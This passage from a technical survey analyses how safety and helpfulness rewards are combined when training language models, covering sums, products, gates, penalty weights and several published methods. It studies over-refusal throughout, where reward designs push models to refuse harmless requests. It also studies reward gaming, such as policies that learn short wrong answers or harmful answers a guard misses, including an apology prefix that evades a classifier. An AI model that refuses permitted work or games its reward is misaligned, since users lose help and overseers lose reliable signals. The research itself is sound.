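| Refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every formula gives the partial answer the highest reward, always 0.5 above the refusal because both responses are fully safe. The formulas differ in how far the refusal scores above the harmful answer. The gap is 4.1 points for the sum with $w = 5$ and 1.1 for the gate, but only 0.1 for both the product and the sum with $w = 1$.

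With $\beta = 0.5$, the product's gap of 0.1 raises the optimal policy's odds of refusing rather than giving the harmful answer by a factor of only $e^{0.2}$, about 1.2, relative to the reference model. The gate raises these odds by a factor of 9, and the sum with $w = 5$ by about 3,600. A much smaller $\beta$ would make the policy strongly favor refusing even with a gap of 0.1, but a small scoring error could then reverse the preference. If the safety scorer gives the harmful answer 0.2 instead of 0, that answer's product is 0.2, twice the refusal's. With $w = 5$, the same error raises the harmful answer's sum to 2, still far below the refusal's 5.1.

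The product does better when the scorer instead underrates a safe answer. Suppose it gives the safe partial answer 0.7. The product falls to 0.42, which still beats the refusal. The sum with $w = 5$ falls to 4.1, one point below the refusal, so the policy would learn to refuse. Under the gate, the partial answer keeps its 0.6 if the pass mark is below 0.7 and drops to −1 if the pass mark is higher. The product therefore limits the damage from false alarms, but it also limits the penalty for harm that the scorer partly misses.

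The product also works only if the helpfulness score is never negative. A raw preference reward can easily be −3, and multiplying that by $s = 0$ gives 0, so an unsafe answer would score higher than an equally unhelpful safe one. A gate has a similar problem if it gives unsafe answers a fixed score of −1 and safe answers sometimes get −3.

On a harmless prompt where the scorer marks every response as safe, all three formulas rank responses by helpfulness alone. The reward then favours refusing only if the helpfulness score overrates refusals. Training on harmful prompts can still make the model refuse harmless ones, because the same parameters produce both responses.

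### Earning one term without the other

In a weighted sum, raising $s$ by 0.1 adds $0.1w$ to the reward, however useless the response is. In a product, it adds $0.1h$, so a useless response gains almost nothing from being safer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect of this difference under GRPO in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They were trying to shorten responses, but the same algebra applies to safety.

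Let $R$ be the reward for the task and $S$ a score that is higher for shorter responses. For the sum $R + \lambda S$, subtracting the group average leaves

$$(R - \mu_R) + \lambda(S - \mu_S)$$

and for the product $RS$ it leaves

$$R(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S(R - \mu_R) - \sigma_{RS}$$

where $\mu$ is a group average and $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance of the two scores. If the model gets a maths problem wrong in every response, $R$ is 0 throughout. The sum still rewards the shorter responses, so the policy learns to give short wrong answers. The product gives every response 0, and the policy learns nothing about length from that problem.

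In Li and colleagues' experiments, every sum they tried quickly shortened responses but hurt task performance, while performance kept improving with the product. Using the product, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 45.2% of the problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, with about 8,400 tokens per response. Plain GRPO reached 39.6% with about 13,100 tokens. In chat training, they also tried a gate that applied the length penalty only to responses above a reward threshold. The gate did worse than plain GRPO at every threshold they tested. They attribute this to the sudden jump in reward at the threshold.

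The product still required choosing a strength. Its length score contained a setting $\alpha$, and at $\alpha = 1$ training behaved much as it did with an ordinary length penalty. A safety scorer has a similar hidden setting in how steeply its scores fall as responses become more harmful.

Refusing a request to gain safety reward is partly analogous to giving a short wrong answer to gain length reward. The policy can almost always earn more from a length term by shortening its response, but refusing a harmless request earns no extra safety reward if the scorer already rates the helpful answer as fully safe. And when a request asks how to build a bomb, refusing is correct. The shortcut that Li and colleagues describe therefore matters for safety mainly where the scorer marks down harmless answers.

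Developers still use weighted sums. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that handles images as well as text and can ask the user a clarifying question before it answers. Earlier rewards for such models encouraged efficiency, and when the researchers reused one for safety training, it discouraged the model from asking questions when a request was risky. Their new reward adds a large safety term, a helpfulness term and a small efficiency term, then subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless inputs. This penalty requires training data that includes harmless inputs labeled as harmless.

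Gates are also in use. Meta was an early adopter of something close to one, since *MidPO* (2025) notes that Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models in 2023 and combined them with a piecewise function. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives a fuller test. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on harmful prompts with two different rewards. The safety-only reward was 1 if the guard model Qwen3Guard rated both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The gated reward was

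$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the raw score from a helpfulness reward model, which can be negative. Taking the minimum stops an unsafe answer with a very low helpfulness score from getting a higher reward by failing the check.

With the model's reasoning mode switched off, the safety-only reward raised the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%, while the gated reward lowered it from the same baseline to 5.3%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so these rates mostly reflect responses to requests that a model might properly refuse. Training with the gated reward led the model to respond to harmful requests with something other than a refusal.

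The measured safety of those responses depends on the judge. The guard model WildGuard rated 98.1% of them safe, compared with 100% for the safety-only reward and 64.7% for the original model. A much larger Qwen model rated 86.5% of them safe, compared with 99.7% and 47.5%. The gate therefore avoided near-universal refusal but lowered safety by about 2 to 13 points relative to the safety-only reward.

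### Why the reward-shaping guarantee does not apply

Reinforcement learning researchers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards good behaviour, a practice called reward shaping. One kind of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, and it is tempting to think of a small safety penalty as harmless for the same reason. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the result for problems in which a learner moves from state to state. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Moving from state $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$ then earns an extra

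$$F(z_t, z_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(z_{t+1}) - \Phi(z_t)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each step adds a token. When $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards over a whole response sum to the end state's potential minus the prompt's, because each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once. All responses lead to the same end state, which has a potential of 0, so the total is $-\Phi(x)$. This depends only on the prompt $x$, so the best policy stays the same.

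Suppose a developer uses this method to discourage dangerous text, by setting $\Phi$ to −2 as soon as a response becomes dangerous and 0 before that. The policy loses 2 points at the dangerous token but gets them back when the response ends, so a harmful answer that scored best without the shaping still scores best with it.

A safety penalty has to keep the 2 points. In the pyrogen example, the harmful answer has the highest helpfulness score, so a penalty that left the best policy unchanged would leave that answer ranked first. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make the best policy worse by the original measure, unless the developer knows more about the problem. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to extra rewards that did not come from a potential. A safety penalty can still leave the best response to a particular harmless prompt unchanged,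 but this depends on how the scorer rates the responses to that prompt, so the developer has to test it.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a weighted sum whose weights come from data. They started with a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness and wanted to add detailed rules to it, such as that a refusal should contain a short apology and should not judge the user.

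An automatic classifier labels each training prompt with the kind of response it should get, which may be a full answer, a brief refusal or, for a user in distress, a sympathetic one. A language model then grades each response on a list of yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology". Its probability of answering yes to statement $i$ is a feature $\phi_i$. There are also features for broader classes, such as an ideal response or one with disallowed content. The total reward is

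$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from the helpfulness reward model. Each kind of response has between 18 and 23 features.

To choose the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, in an order that the rules determine. For a prompt that the model should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the disallowed content. For each pair of responses in which $a$ should rank above $b$, the fitting procedure minimises

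$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

This loss reaches zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If the helpfulness reward model scores a harmful answer 2 points above a refusal, the rules have to shift the difference by 3 points in favor of the refusal. The fitted weights therefore depend on the reward model they correct. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

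Under the rules, refusing a prompt that deserves an answer is undesirable, so the combined reward also discourages over-refusal. The researchers compared the method with training on helpfulness data alone and with training that also used human comparisons of responses to safety prompts. Members of the team judged the models' responses without knowing which model had produced each one.

| Training | No disallowed content | No over-refusal |
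|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Plus human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards removed most of the over-refusal that came with the human comparisons, but they left the model somewhat less safe. The difference in safety is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. An automatic check found disallowed content in about 4% of responses from the rule-trained model, compared with 0.2% from the model trained on human comparisons and 31% from the model trained on helpfulness data alone. The check used the same kind of rule grader as the training, but two other classifiers also ranked the rule-trained model as less safe than the one trained on human comparisons.

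The first attempt with human comparisons produced a model that got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced the refusals to the comparison data, where refusals of harmful prompts ranked highly but only a third of the harmless prompts included a low-ranked refusal. The reward model had therefore learned to score refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up 1% of its training data. The baseline in the table comes from a second attempt, for which the researchers added a low-ranked refusal for every harmless prompt.

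Adding the rules to the reward model trained on these corrected comparisons reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points in a smaller policy. Rules can therefore correct a reward model that favors refusals too much, at least when the grader is accurate. Using a smaller grader left safety about the same but increased over-refusal. The smallest grader judged the statements correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest.

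The fitted weights also did better on over-refusal than weights set by hand. In the smaller policy, the fitted weights gave about 6% over-refusal and 5% unsafe responses. Hand-set weights gave 10% and 4%, and making them ten times larger gave 12% and 1%. (The paper's table of these results seems to have two column headings swapped, and these figures follow the text.)

Errors in the prompt labels remain a weakness. Human labellers agreed with 90% of the classifier's decisions that a prompt should be refused. On the other 10%, the rules could be rewarding refusals that the labellers didn't want.

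### Safe-completions

Safe-completion training uses the product reward described earlier for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues give a response $s = 1$ if it fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, $s = 0$ for a severe or definite violation, and values in between for borderline cases. A response can score as helpful either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

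Counting the second kind of help can widen the 0.1 gap. In the pyrogen example, a bare refusal has a helpfulness score of 0.1, so it barely beats the harmful answer's 0. If a refusal with a good explanation and useful alternatives scores 0.5, the gap is five times larger. The reward then depends heavily on how well the helpfulness scorer judges refusals, since a scorer that counted only direct help would make the gap small again.

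The controlled comparison used two models trained with a setup like that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. For the human evaluation, Yuan and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT on topics related to illicit behaviour and had three to five outside reviewers judge each pair of responses. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
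|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled comparison, safe-completions also reduced by a third the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

An automatic grader gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scale itself. A flat refusal scores 1 and a response with safety education scores at least 2, so any method that replaces flat refusals with explanations would score higher. The reviewers preferred the new responses without using such a scale, which is stronger evidence that users would find them more useful.

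The researchers looked separately at 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled comparison, safety stayed level and helpfulness rose by about half a point. For the released models, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that differences in architecture, data and general ability confound the comparison of o3 with GPT-5, and that the classifier that sorted prompts by intent tended to label borderline ones malicious. In the controlled comparison, they report a small loss of safety on malicious prompts about illicit activities, but argue that the extra failures were probably mild. A product that gives similar rewards to a refusal and a harmful answer could cause such a loss. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the researchers did not compare the product with a sum or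 a gate while holding everything else fixed.

### Paying separately for compliance

Some developers use different rewards for different kinds of prompt rather than setting one trade-off for all of them. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores responses to harmful prompts with a moderation classifier and responses to harmless prompts by how well they complete the task. This balanced safety and refusals better than using one preference reward for all prompts. *AlphaAlign* (2025) detects refusals by their wording and adds a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts. It does not give safe but mediocre answers a negative score, because that could interfere with the safety reward.

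A more elaborate version appears in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. Their model can look up a list of 107 safety rules before it answers, and learns when to do so. The reward is

$$R = P_h P_f (R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

A safe response to a harmful prompt earns a safety reward $R_s$ of 1.5. If a prompt sounds sensitive but is harmless, a safe response earns 0.5, and complying with the request earns another 1.0 through $R_c$. Answering such a prompt therefore earns 1.5, the same as refusing a harmful one, while refusing it earns 0.5. $P_r$ subtracts 0.4 for each faulty look-up. $P_h$ sets the whole reward to zero if the model invents a rule without looking it up, and $P_f$ penalises formatting errors.

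This design combines a sum with a gate and rewards compliance, so answering scores one point more than refusing. However, it does not measure how helpful a response is, so a poor answer to a sensitive prompt gets the same reward as an excellent one, and a bare refusal of a harmful prompt gets the same reward as a refusal that offers useful alternatives.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models, first by imitation and then with this reward. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 65.7% to 98.9%, while average over-refusal was 6.0% before and after. Over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 19.8% to 6.0%, but rose on the other four tests, including from 3.2% to 7.6% on XSTest. The harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench's larger collection, so the model may have learned that benchmark's style of prompt better than it learned to recognise harmless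 requests in general. The evaluation also used a guard model from the same family as the one that supplied the reward, so the two may make the same mistakes.

The reward accounts for only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the look-ups or the imitation stage, safety was more than 10 points lower at all three model sizes. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning reduced over-refusal from 16.3% after imitation to 6.0%. This stage used a modified GRPO that gives more weight to whichever behaviour, looking up rules or answering directly, is rarer in a group of responses. Plain GRPO with the same reward did slightly better on both safety and over-refusal, so the drop in over-refusal did not depend on the modification.

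The modification was meant to stop the model looking up rules too often. The researchers also tried a simpler fix, subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever the model looked up a rule for a sensitive but harmless prompt. The model stopped looking up rules for those prompts altogether in fewer than 50 training steps. Over-refusal was 5.5%, compared with 4.4% without the penalty, and the average score on general reasoning tests fell by 2 points. The penalty is small next to a reward of 1.5, but if every response in a group would otherwise receive the full 1.5, it is the only source of difference between their rewards.

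## Setting a fixed penalty weight

A developer who subtracts a safety penalty from the preference reward has to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$. A small weight can leave harmful answers with a higher total reward than safe ones, but a large weight can make the best policy refuse almost everything if the safety scorer makes mistakes. Several theorems about reinforcement learning imply that a penalty can't be too large, but they assume a scorer that makes no mistakes.

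### The weight relative to β and the rewards

Replacing $r$ with $r - \lambda c$ in the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the scorer gives 1 to responses it flags as unsafe and 0 to the rest. The penalty then multiplies the odds of a flagged response against an unflagged one by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. A weight of 4 divides these odds by about 55 if $\beta$ is 1, 3,000 if $\beta$ is 0.5, and 1.5 if $\beta$ is 10. A published value of $\lambda$ is therefore of little use without the $\beta$ used with it.

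The scale of the preference rewards matters too. A flagged response $y_f$ becomes less likely than an unflagged response $y_u$ only if

$$\lambda > r(x,y_f) - r(x,y_u) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_u \mid x)}$$

The penalty weight has to exceed the flagged response's advantage in reward plus any advantage it gets from being more likely under the reference model. When $\beta$ is very small, the second advantage has little effect.

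In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, the scorer flags only the harmful one, and $\beta = 1$. The last three columns show the best policy for each weight.

| Response | Reference model | Reward | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 50% | 2 | 80.6% | 7.1% | 0.02% |
| Safe partial answer | 30% | 1 | 17.8% | 85.2% | 91.7% |
| Refusal | 20% | −1 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 8.3% |

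Raising the weight from 4 to 10 barely changes the refusal rate. The penalty moves probability from the harmful answer to the other two responses in a fixed ratio of about 11 to 1, so even an infinite weight would raise refusals only to 8.3%. If the scorer is right about every response, a penalty much larger than necessary doesn't harm the best policy.

The same weight would have less effect with a reward model whose scores are more spread out. If the rewards were twice as spread out, at 4, 2 and −2, a weight of 4 would leave the harmful answer at 18% instead of 7%. Algorithms that rescale the rewards within a group also change how $\lambda$ affects each update, so a weight that works in one training setup may not work in another.

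### When the scorer flags the safe answer

Now suppose the scorer wrongly flags the safe partial answer as well, so that only the refusal escapes the penalty.

| Response | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 80.6% | 43.3% | 0.2% |
| Safe partial answer | 17.8% | 9.6% | 0.05% |
| Refusal | 1.6% | 47.1% | 99.7% |

At a weight of 4, the false alarm makes the policy less safe as well as less helpful. The harmful answer keeps 43% of the probability, compared with 7% under the accurate scorer, because the penalty now falls equally on the safe answer, its main competitor. A developer who monitors only the rate of harmful answers would probably respond by raising the weight. Refusals would then replace nearly all of the harmful answers, but also nearly all of the safe ones.

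Most scorers give graded scores, and then the size of the error matters. Suppose the harmful answer scores 1, the refusal scores 0, and the safe answer scores $c$ when it should score 0. For the safe answer to be the most likely response, two conditions must hold:

$$\lambda(1-c) > 1 + \log\tfrac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 1.5, \qquad \lambda c < 2 + \log\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 2.4$$

The left-hand condition makes the safe answer more likely than the harmful one, and the right-hand condition keeps it more likely than the refusal. If $c$ is 0.3, any weight between about 2.2 and 8.0 works. At a weight of 4, the best policy gives the safe answer 63% of the time, and at 10 it refuses 64% of the time. If $c$ is 0.5, only weights between 3.0 and 4.8 work. Once $c$ passes about 0.61, no weight makes the safe answer the most likely response, and only a better scorer or a different reward would help.

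A fixed weight also has to suit every prompt. Suppose that on another prompt the harmful answer leads the safe one by 9 points instead of 1, and the scorer makes no mistakes there. That prompt needs a weight above 9.5, which is outside the range for a prompt where the safe answer scores 0.3. The average reward and average cost don't reveal this conflict, so it helps to try several weights, as *Safe RLHF* did with seven, and to look at individual prompts under each.

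### Theorems that favour large penalties

The case for a large penalty comes mostly from research on robots and other controlled systems. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that must never enter certain failure states, such as a robot on a shelf that must not hit the floor. Other states make failure unavoidable, such as when the robot has just left the shelf. The researchers subtract a penalty from the reward when the system fails and ask when the best controller for this altered reward is also the best of those that never fail.

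They prove that above some finite penalty, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and performs the original task as well as any safe controller could. The reasoning resembles the three-response example with an accurate scorer. The penalty lowers the value only of paths that end in failure. Once the best controller avoids those paths, it never incurs the penalty, so increasing the penalty further has no effect.

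The threshold can still be high. If failure comes long after the mistake that caused it, discounting reduces how much the penalty counts against that mistake, so the required penalty grows exponentially with the delay. In a satellite simulation with a reward of at most 1 per step, Massiani and colleagues needed a penalty of 111.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simple formula for the same kind of threshold. Rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and an unavoidable violation happens within $H$ steps. An agent that violates safety is stuck in the unsafe state and loses $C$ points at every step from then on. The best it can hope for on an unsafe path is $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps followed by $-C$ forever, while the worst safe path earns $r_{\min}$ forever. The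 safe path wins if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $H = 10$, the penalty per step has to exceed 0.11 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1.87 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Both results assume that each action has a predictable outcome. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows for chance, so even a careful agent may sometimes end up in an unsafe state. Its penalty is the range of the rewards multiplied by the longest expected time to finish a task, divided by what the paper calls controllability. Controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely, measured for each pair of policies from the starting point where they differ most. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and tasks take at most two steps on average, the penalty is 2 points when controllability is 1 and 20 points when it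 is 0.1. The paper presents this penalty as an exact threshold, but a smaller one sometimes sufficed in its own example, so it is better treated as a cautious estimate.

None of these papers recommends an enormous penalty in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties made training take longer in a small grid world where the agent had to avoid lava. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

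### Do the premises hold for language models?

If a language model's response gets one score at the end and there is no KL term, the theorems imply that the best policy is safe whenever $\lambda$ exceeds the largest lead in reward, before the penalty, that any flagged response has over the best unflagged response to the same prompt. Some of the theorems' premises fit language models well, since adding a token to a text has a predictable result and a safe response almost always exists because the model can refuse.

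A theorem about the best policy requires only that a safe response exists, but training can reward only the responses that the policy samples. In Balbastre and colleagues' unlearning experiments, the larger models almost never produced the broad-topic answers that would have scored well. If the policy samples only harmful answers and refusals, a larger penalty teaches it to refuse, even if a safe partial answer would score higher.

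A fixed penalty weight requires a known bound on rewards, but a reward model can in principle output any number. Developers can clip the scores or measure their range. Thomas and colleagues recompute the range from observed rewards during training and set the penalty from it. But training moves a language model towards responses with unusually high rewards, so the reward differences observed at the start may underestimate later ones. A developer who allows for the worst case will also choose a weight far larger than most prompts require. This excess increases the effect of every false alarm, which the theorems don't account for.

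Whether a violation is penalized depends partly on chance, because the scorer misses some violations. In the earlier example, a harmful answer scored 1 point more than a refusal, and putting an apology in front reduced WildGuard-7B's detection rate to about 30%. The average penalty for such answers is then $0.3\lambda$, so the weight has to exceed about 3.3 before refusing scores better. This is similar to dividing by controllability, since a rarely detected violation needs a larger penalty. But a guard model normally gives the same text the same label every time, so if the policy learns to produce a harmful answer that the guard always misses, no weight will lower that answer's reward.

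With a KL term, the best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce, so no finite penalty weight removes harmful answers completely. In the three-response example with the accurate scorer, reducing the harmful answer's probability to 1% takes a weight of about 6.

Many developers would accept a limit of that kind, but the theorem of Massiani and colleagues applies only when the permitted risk is zero. In their example, an agent earns 1 point for a forbidden action and none for the permitted one, and may take the forbidden action up to 10% of the time. With a penalty below a critical value, the best policy always takes the forbidden action, and with a penalty above that value it never does. At the critical value every policy scores the same, so no fixed penalty singles out the policy that takes the forbidden action exactly 10% of the time. Adding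 a KL term makes the best policy change gradually with the penalty weight, but the developer still has to find the right weight.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns agreement among annotators into points of preference reward. If 95% of annotators prefer one response, it gets about 2.9 points more than the other, even if each of them thinks it only slightly better. If they split 60 to 40 over a choice with serious consequences, the gap is 0.4 points. A fixed penalty of 4 points therefore doesn't represent the same trade between helpfulness and harm on every prompt.

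The theorem's hardest premise to satisfy is that the scorer is correct. Engineers can define failure for a satellite as crashing or drifting out of radio range and measure both, but language model developers have to rely on a classifier's estimate of harm. If the classifier flags safe answers, the theorem still holds for the flagged responses, so the best policy avoids those safe answers too. It is optimal only among unflagged responses, and on some prompts those are all refusals.

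Finally, the theorems apply to a controller that can choose its action in each state independently, but training a language model on one prompt also changes its responses to others. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis does not hold for neural-network controllers, and leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for such controllers.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a paper they revised in June 2026, apply a fixed penalty to language models and claim a guarantee for it. They start from the method of *Safe RLHF*, which uses a multiplier that changes during training, and replace both the multiplier and the cost model. Their objective is

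$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\theta),\,0\big), \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d$$

where $J_R$ is the average preference reward and $d$ is the highest average cost that the developer will accept. The penalty is "rectified", which means that it applies only to the part of the average cost above the limit. In training, the algorithm computes the average cost of each batch. If it exceeds $d$, the update includes the cost with weight $\lambda$, and otherwise the update ignores cost altogether.

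Rectifying the penalty solves the problem in the example of the forbidden action. If the agent takes that action with probability $\theta$, its score becomes $\theta - \lambda\max(\theta - 0.1, 0)$. This score is highest at $\theta = 0.1$ for any weight $\lambda$ above 1, so the developer no longer has to find a single critical weight. Mathematicians call a penalty exact when a finite weight gives the same solution as the original constraint.

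The paper's theorem allows some violation of the cost limit, although the abstract describes the method as "guaranteeing feasibility", which means keeping within the limit. If every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, then the best policy should exceed the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ and earn at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The required weight grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

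The proof also assumes that the best safe policy has an average reward of at least zero, which does not follow from the bounds on the rewards. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe answer has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, and $d = 0$. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the theorem gives a weight of 1.67. The harmful answer then scores $1 - 1.67 = -0.67$, which is higher than the safe answer's −1, so the best policy always gives the harmful answer and exceeds the limit by 1. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies, so there is no reason to expect the assumption to hold for preference rewards. Doubling the weight to $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ fixes the proof.

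An exact guarantee is possible under an extra condition. Suppose that the cost limit is $d = 0.1$, and that always refusing has zero cost and loses at most 4 points of average reward compared with any other policy. If a policy's average cost exceeds the limit by $v$, replacing a fraction $v/(v+0.1)$ of its responses with refusals brings the cost down to the limit. This lowers the average reward by less than $40v$ and the penalty by $\lambda v$. With a weight $\lambda$ of 40 or more, the replacement always improves the penalized reward, so the best policy stays within the limit. This calculation, like the theorem in the paper, leaves out the KL term. Including it would raise the required weight to offset the KL penalty for moving towards refusals.

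Even a repaired theorem would apply only to the best policy among all possible ones, and to the cost the scorer assigns. It wouldn't guarantee that PPO will find that policy in a 7-billion-parameter network, or that the scorer is right. The paper's settings are also far from those the theorem requires. Pandit and colleagues chose $\lambda = 20$ by experiment and clipped scores at 50. If that clip is the bound on the reward, the theorem allows an excess cost of $50/20 = 2.5$, although the cost itself can't exceed 1. They acknowledge using a moderate weight and no information about $R_{\max}$.

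The paper lists the limit $d$ as −0.4 and −0.5, although costs lie between 0 and 1. If those values were literal, the average cost would always be above the limit, and the method would reduce to subtracting $20c$ from the reward. The minus sign may only reflect a convention in the code, since the paper elsewhere treats costs below 0.5 as safe.

A limit on the average also gives no guarantee about a particular response. Suppose $d$ is 0.1 and a batch contains ten responses, nine with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 1. The average equals the limit, so the harmful response triggers no penalty. If a second harmful response appears, the penalty applies at full weight to the whole batch, including safe responses with middling scores. The researchers criticise multipliers for guaranteeing safety only on average across training iterations, but their own method guarantees it only on average across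 prompts and responses.

### What the fixed penalty achieved

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Pandit and colleagues trained four policies, one for each combination of the old or new cost model with the old or new way of applying the cost. Human reviewers then judged the policies' responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench.

| Cost model | How the cost enters training | Safe | Safe and helpful |
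|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The new cost model alone improved safety by 14 points, and the new penalty improved it by about 10. WildGuard, which was not used in training, ranked the four policies in the same order. In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the full method to *Safe RLHF* about 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win.

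It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from fixing the weight, because the comparison also changes the cost model and the shape of the penalty. The old cost model gives scores that can go well above 1 or below 0, while the new one gives probabilities, so the same weight or limit doesn't mean the same thing with both.

Much of this success is due to the cost model. *Safe RLHF* trains its cost model partly on comparisons of which response is more harmful. When both responses are safe, the comparison still raises the cost of the less safe one, and enough comparisons can push that cost into the unsafe range. Pandit and colleagues train theirs only on labels of "safe" or "unsafe". When they trained this design on the *Safe RLHF* data, it wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe test responses and missed 8 of 534 unsafe ones. The original model missed none but flagged 422 of the safe ones. At that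 rate of false alarms, a large weight could make nearly any answer score below a refusal. The rate is so high that a mismatch in thresholds may have contributed to it.

However, the labels do not quite match the intended objective. Annotators marked a response as unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. In one example, the user asks how citizens in a dystopian plot could smuggle information past surveillance, and the response suggests secret codes, hidden messages in art and the Tor browser. Annotators labelled this response "unsafe", and the cost model gives it 0.994. The cost model has learned its labels correctly, but training a policy against it strongly pushes the policy to stop helping novelists.

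The researchers also tested a larger weight, with $\lambda$ fixed at 30. Every response to both ordinary and jailbreak prompts moved into the region that the cost model classifies as safe, but many responses had much lower rewards. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to heavy penalties on responses that were safe but borderline. If the cost model had been accurate and given every safe response 0, the extra weight should have made little difference to the best policy. In one of their examples, the cost model gives 0.35 to a flat refusal to explain social engineering, which is manipulating people into revealing information, and 0.005 to another safe response. At a weight of 30, that difference amounts to about 10 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, even 7 points would outweigh a preference shared by 99.9% of annotators.

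A cost limit on each response would avoid this. To choose among several finished responses, the paper uses the score $r - \lambda\max(c - d, 0)$, which does not penalize a response whose cost is below $d$. The researchers argue that enforcing safety on every sample in training would be brittle, because it would have to control the worst possible response. But a developer could use this score as an ordinary reward and average it over the sampled responses. In the earlier example, where a safe answer wrongly receives a cost of 0.3, a limit of 0.4 would exempt that answer at any weight, and the harmful answer would still lose $0.6\lambda$. A safe answer wrongly given a cost above the limit would still be penalized.

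It is less clear from these results whether the new policy refuses too often. JailbreakBench contains harmful requests, so a policy can do well on it by refusing more. A response can also count as safe without being good. When asked how to launder money through a business, the new model falsely replied that this is impossible because it is illegal. The closest test of over-refusal used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. Based on human judgments, 225 of the new policy's responses were scored as correct, compared with 221 for *Safe RLHF*. However, the scoring formula counts responses that reviewers judged safe, and a needless refusal is also safe, so these counts may not show how often either model refused.

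### Several penalties in one reward

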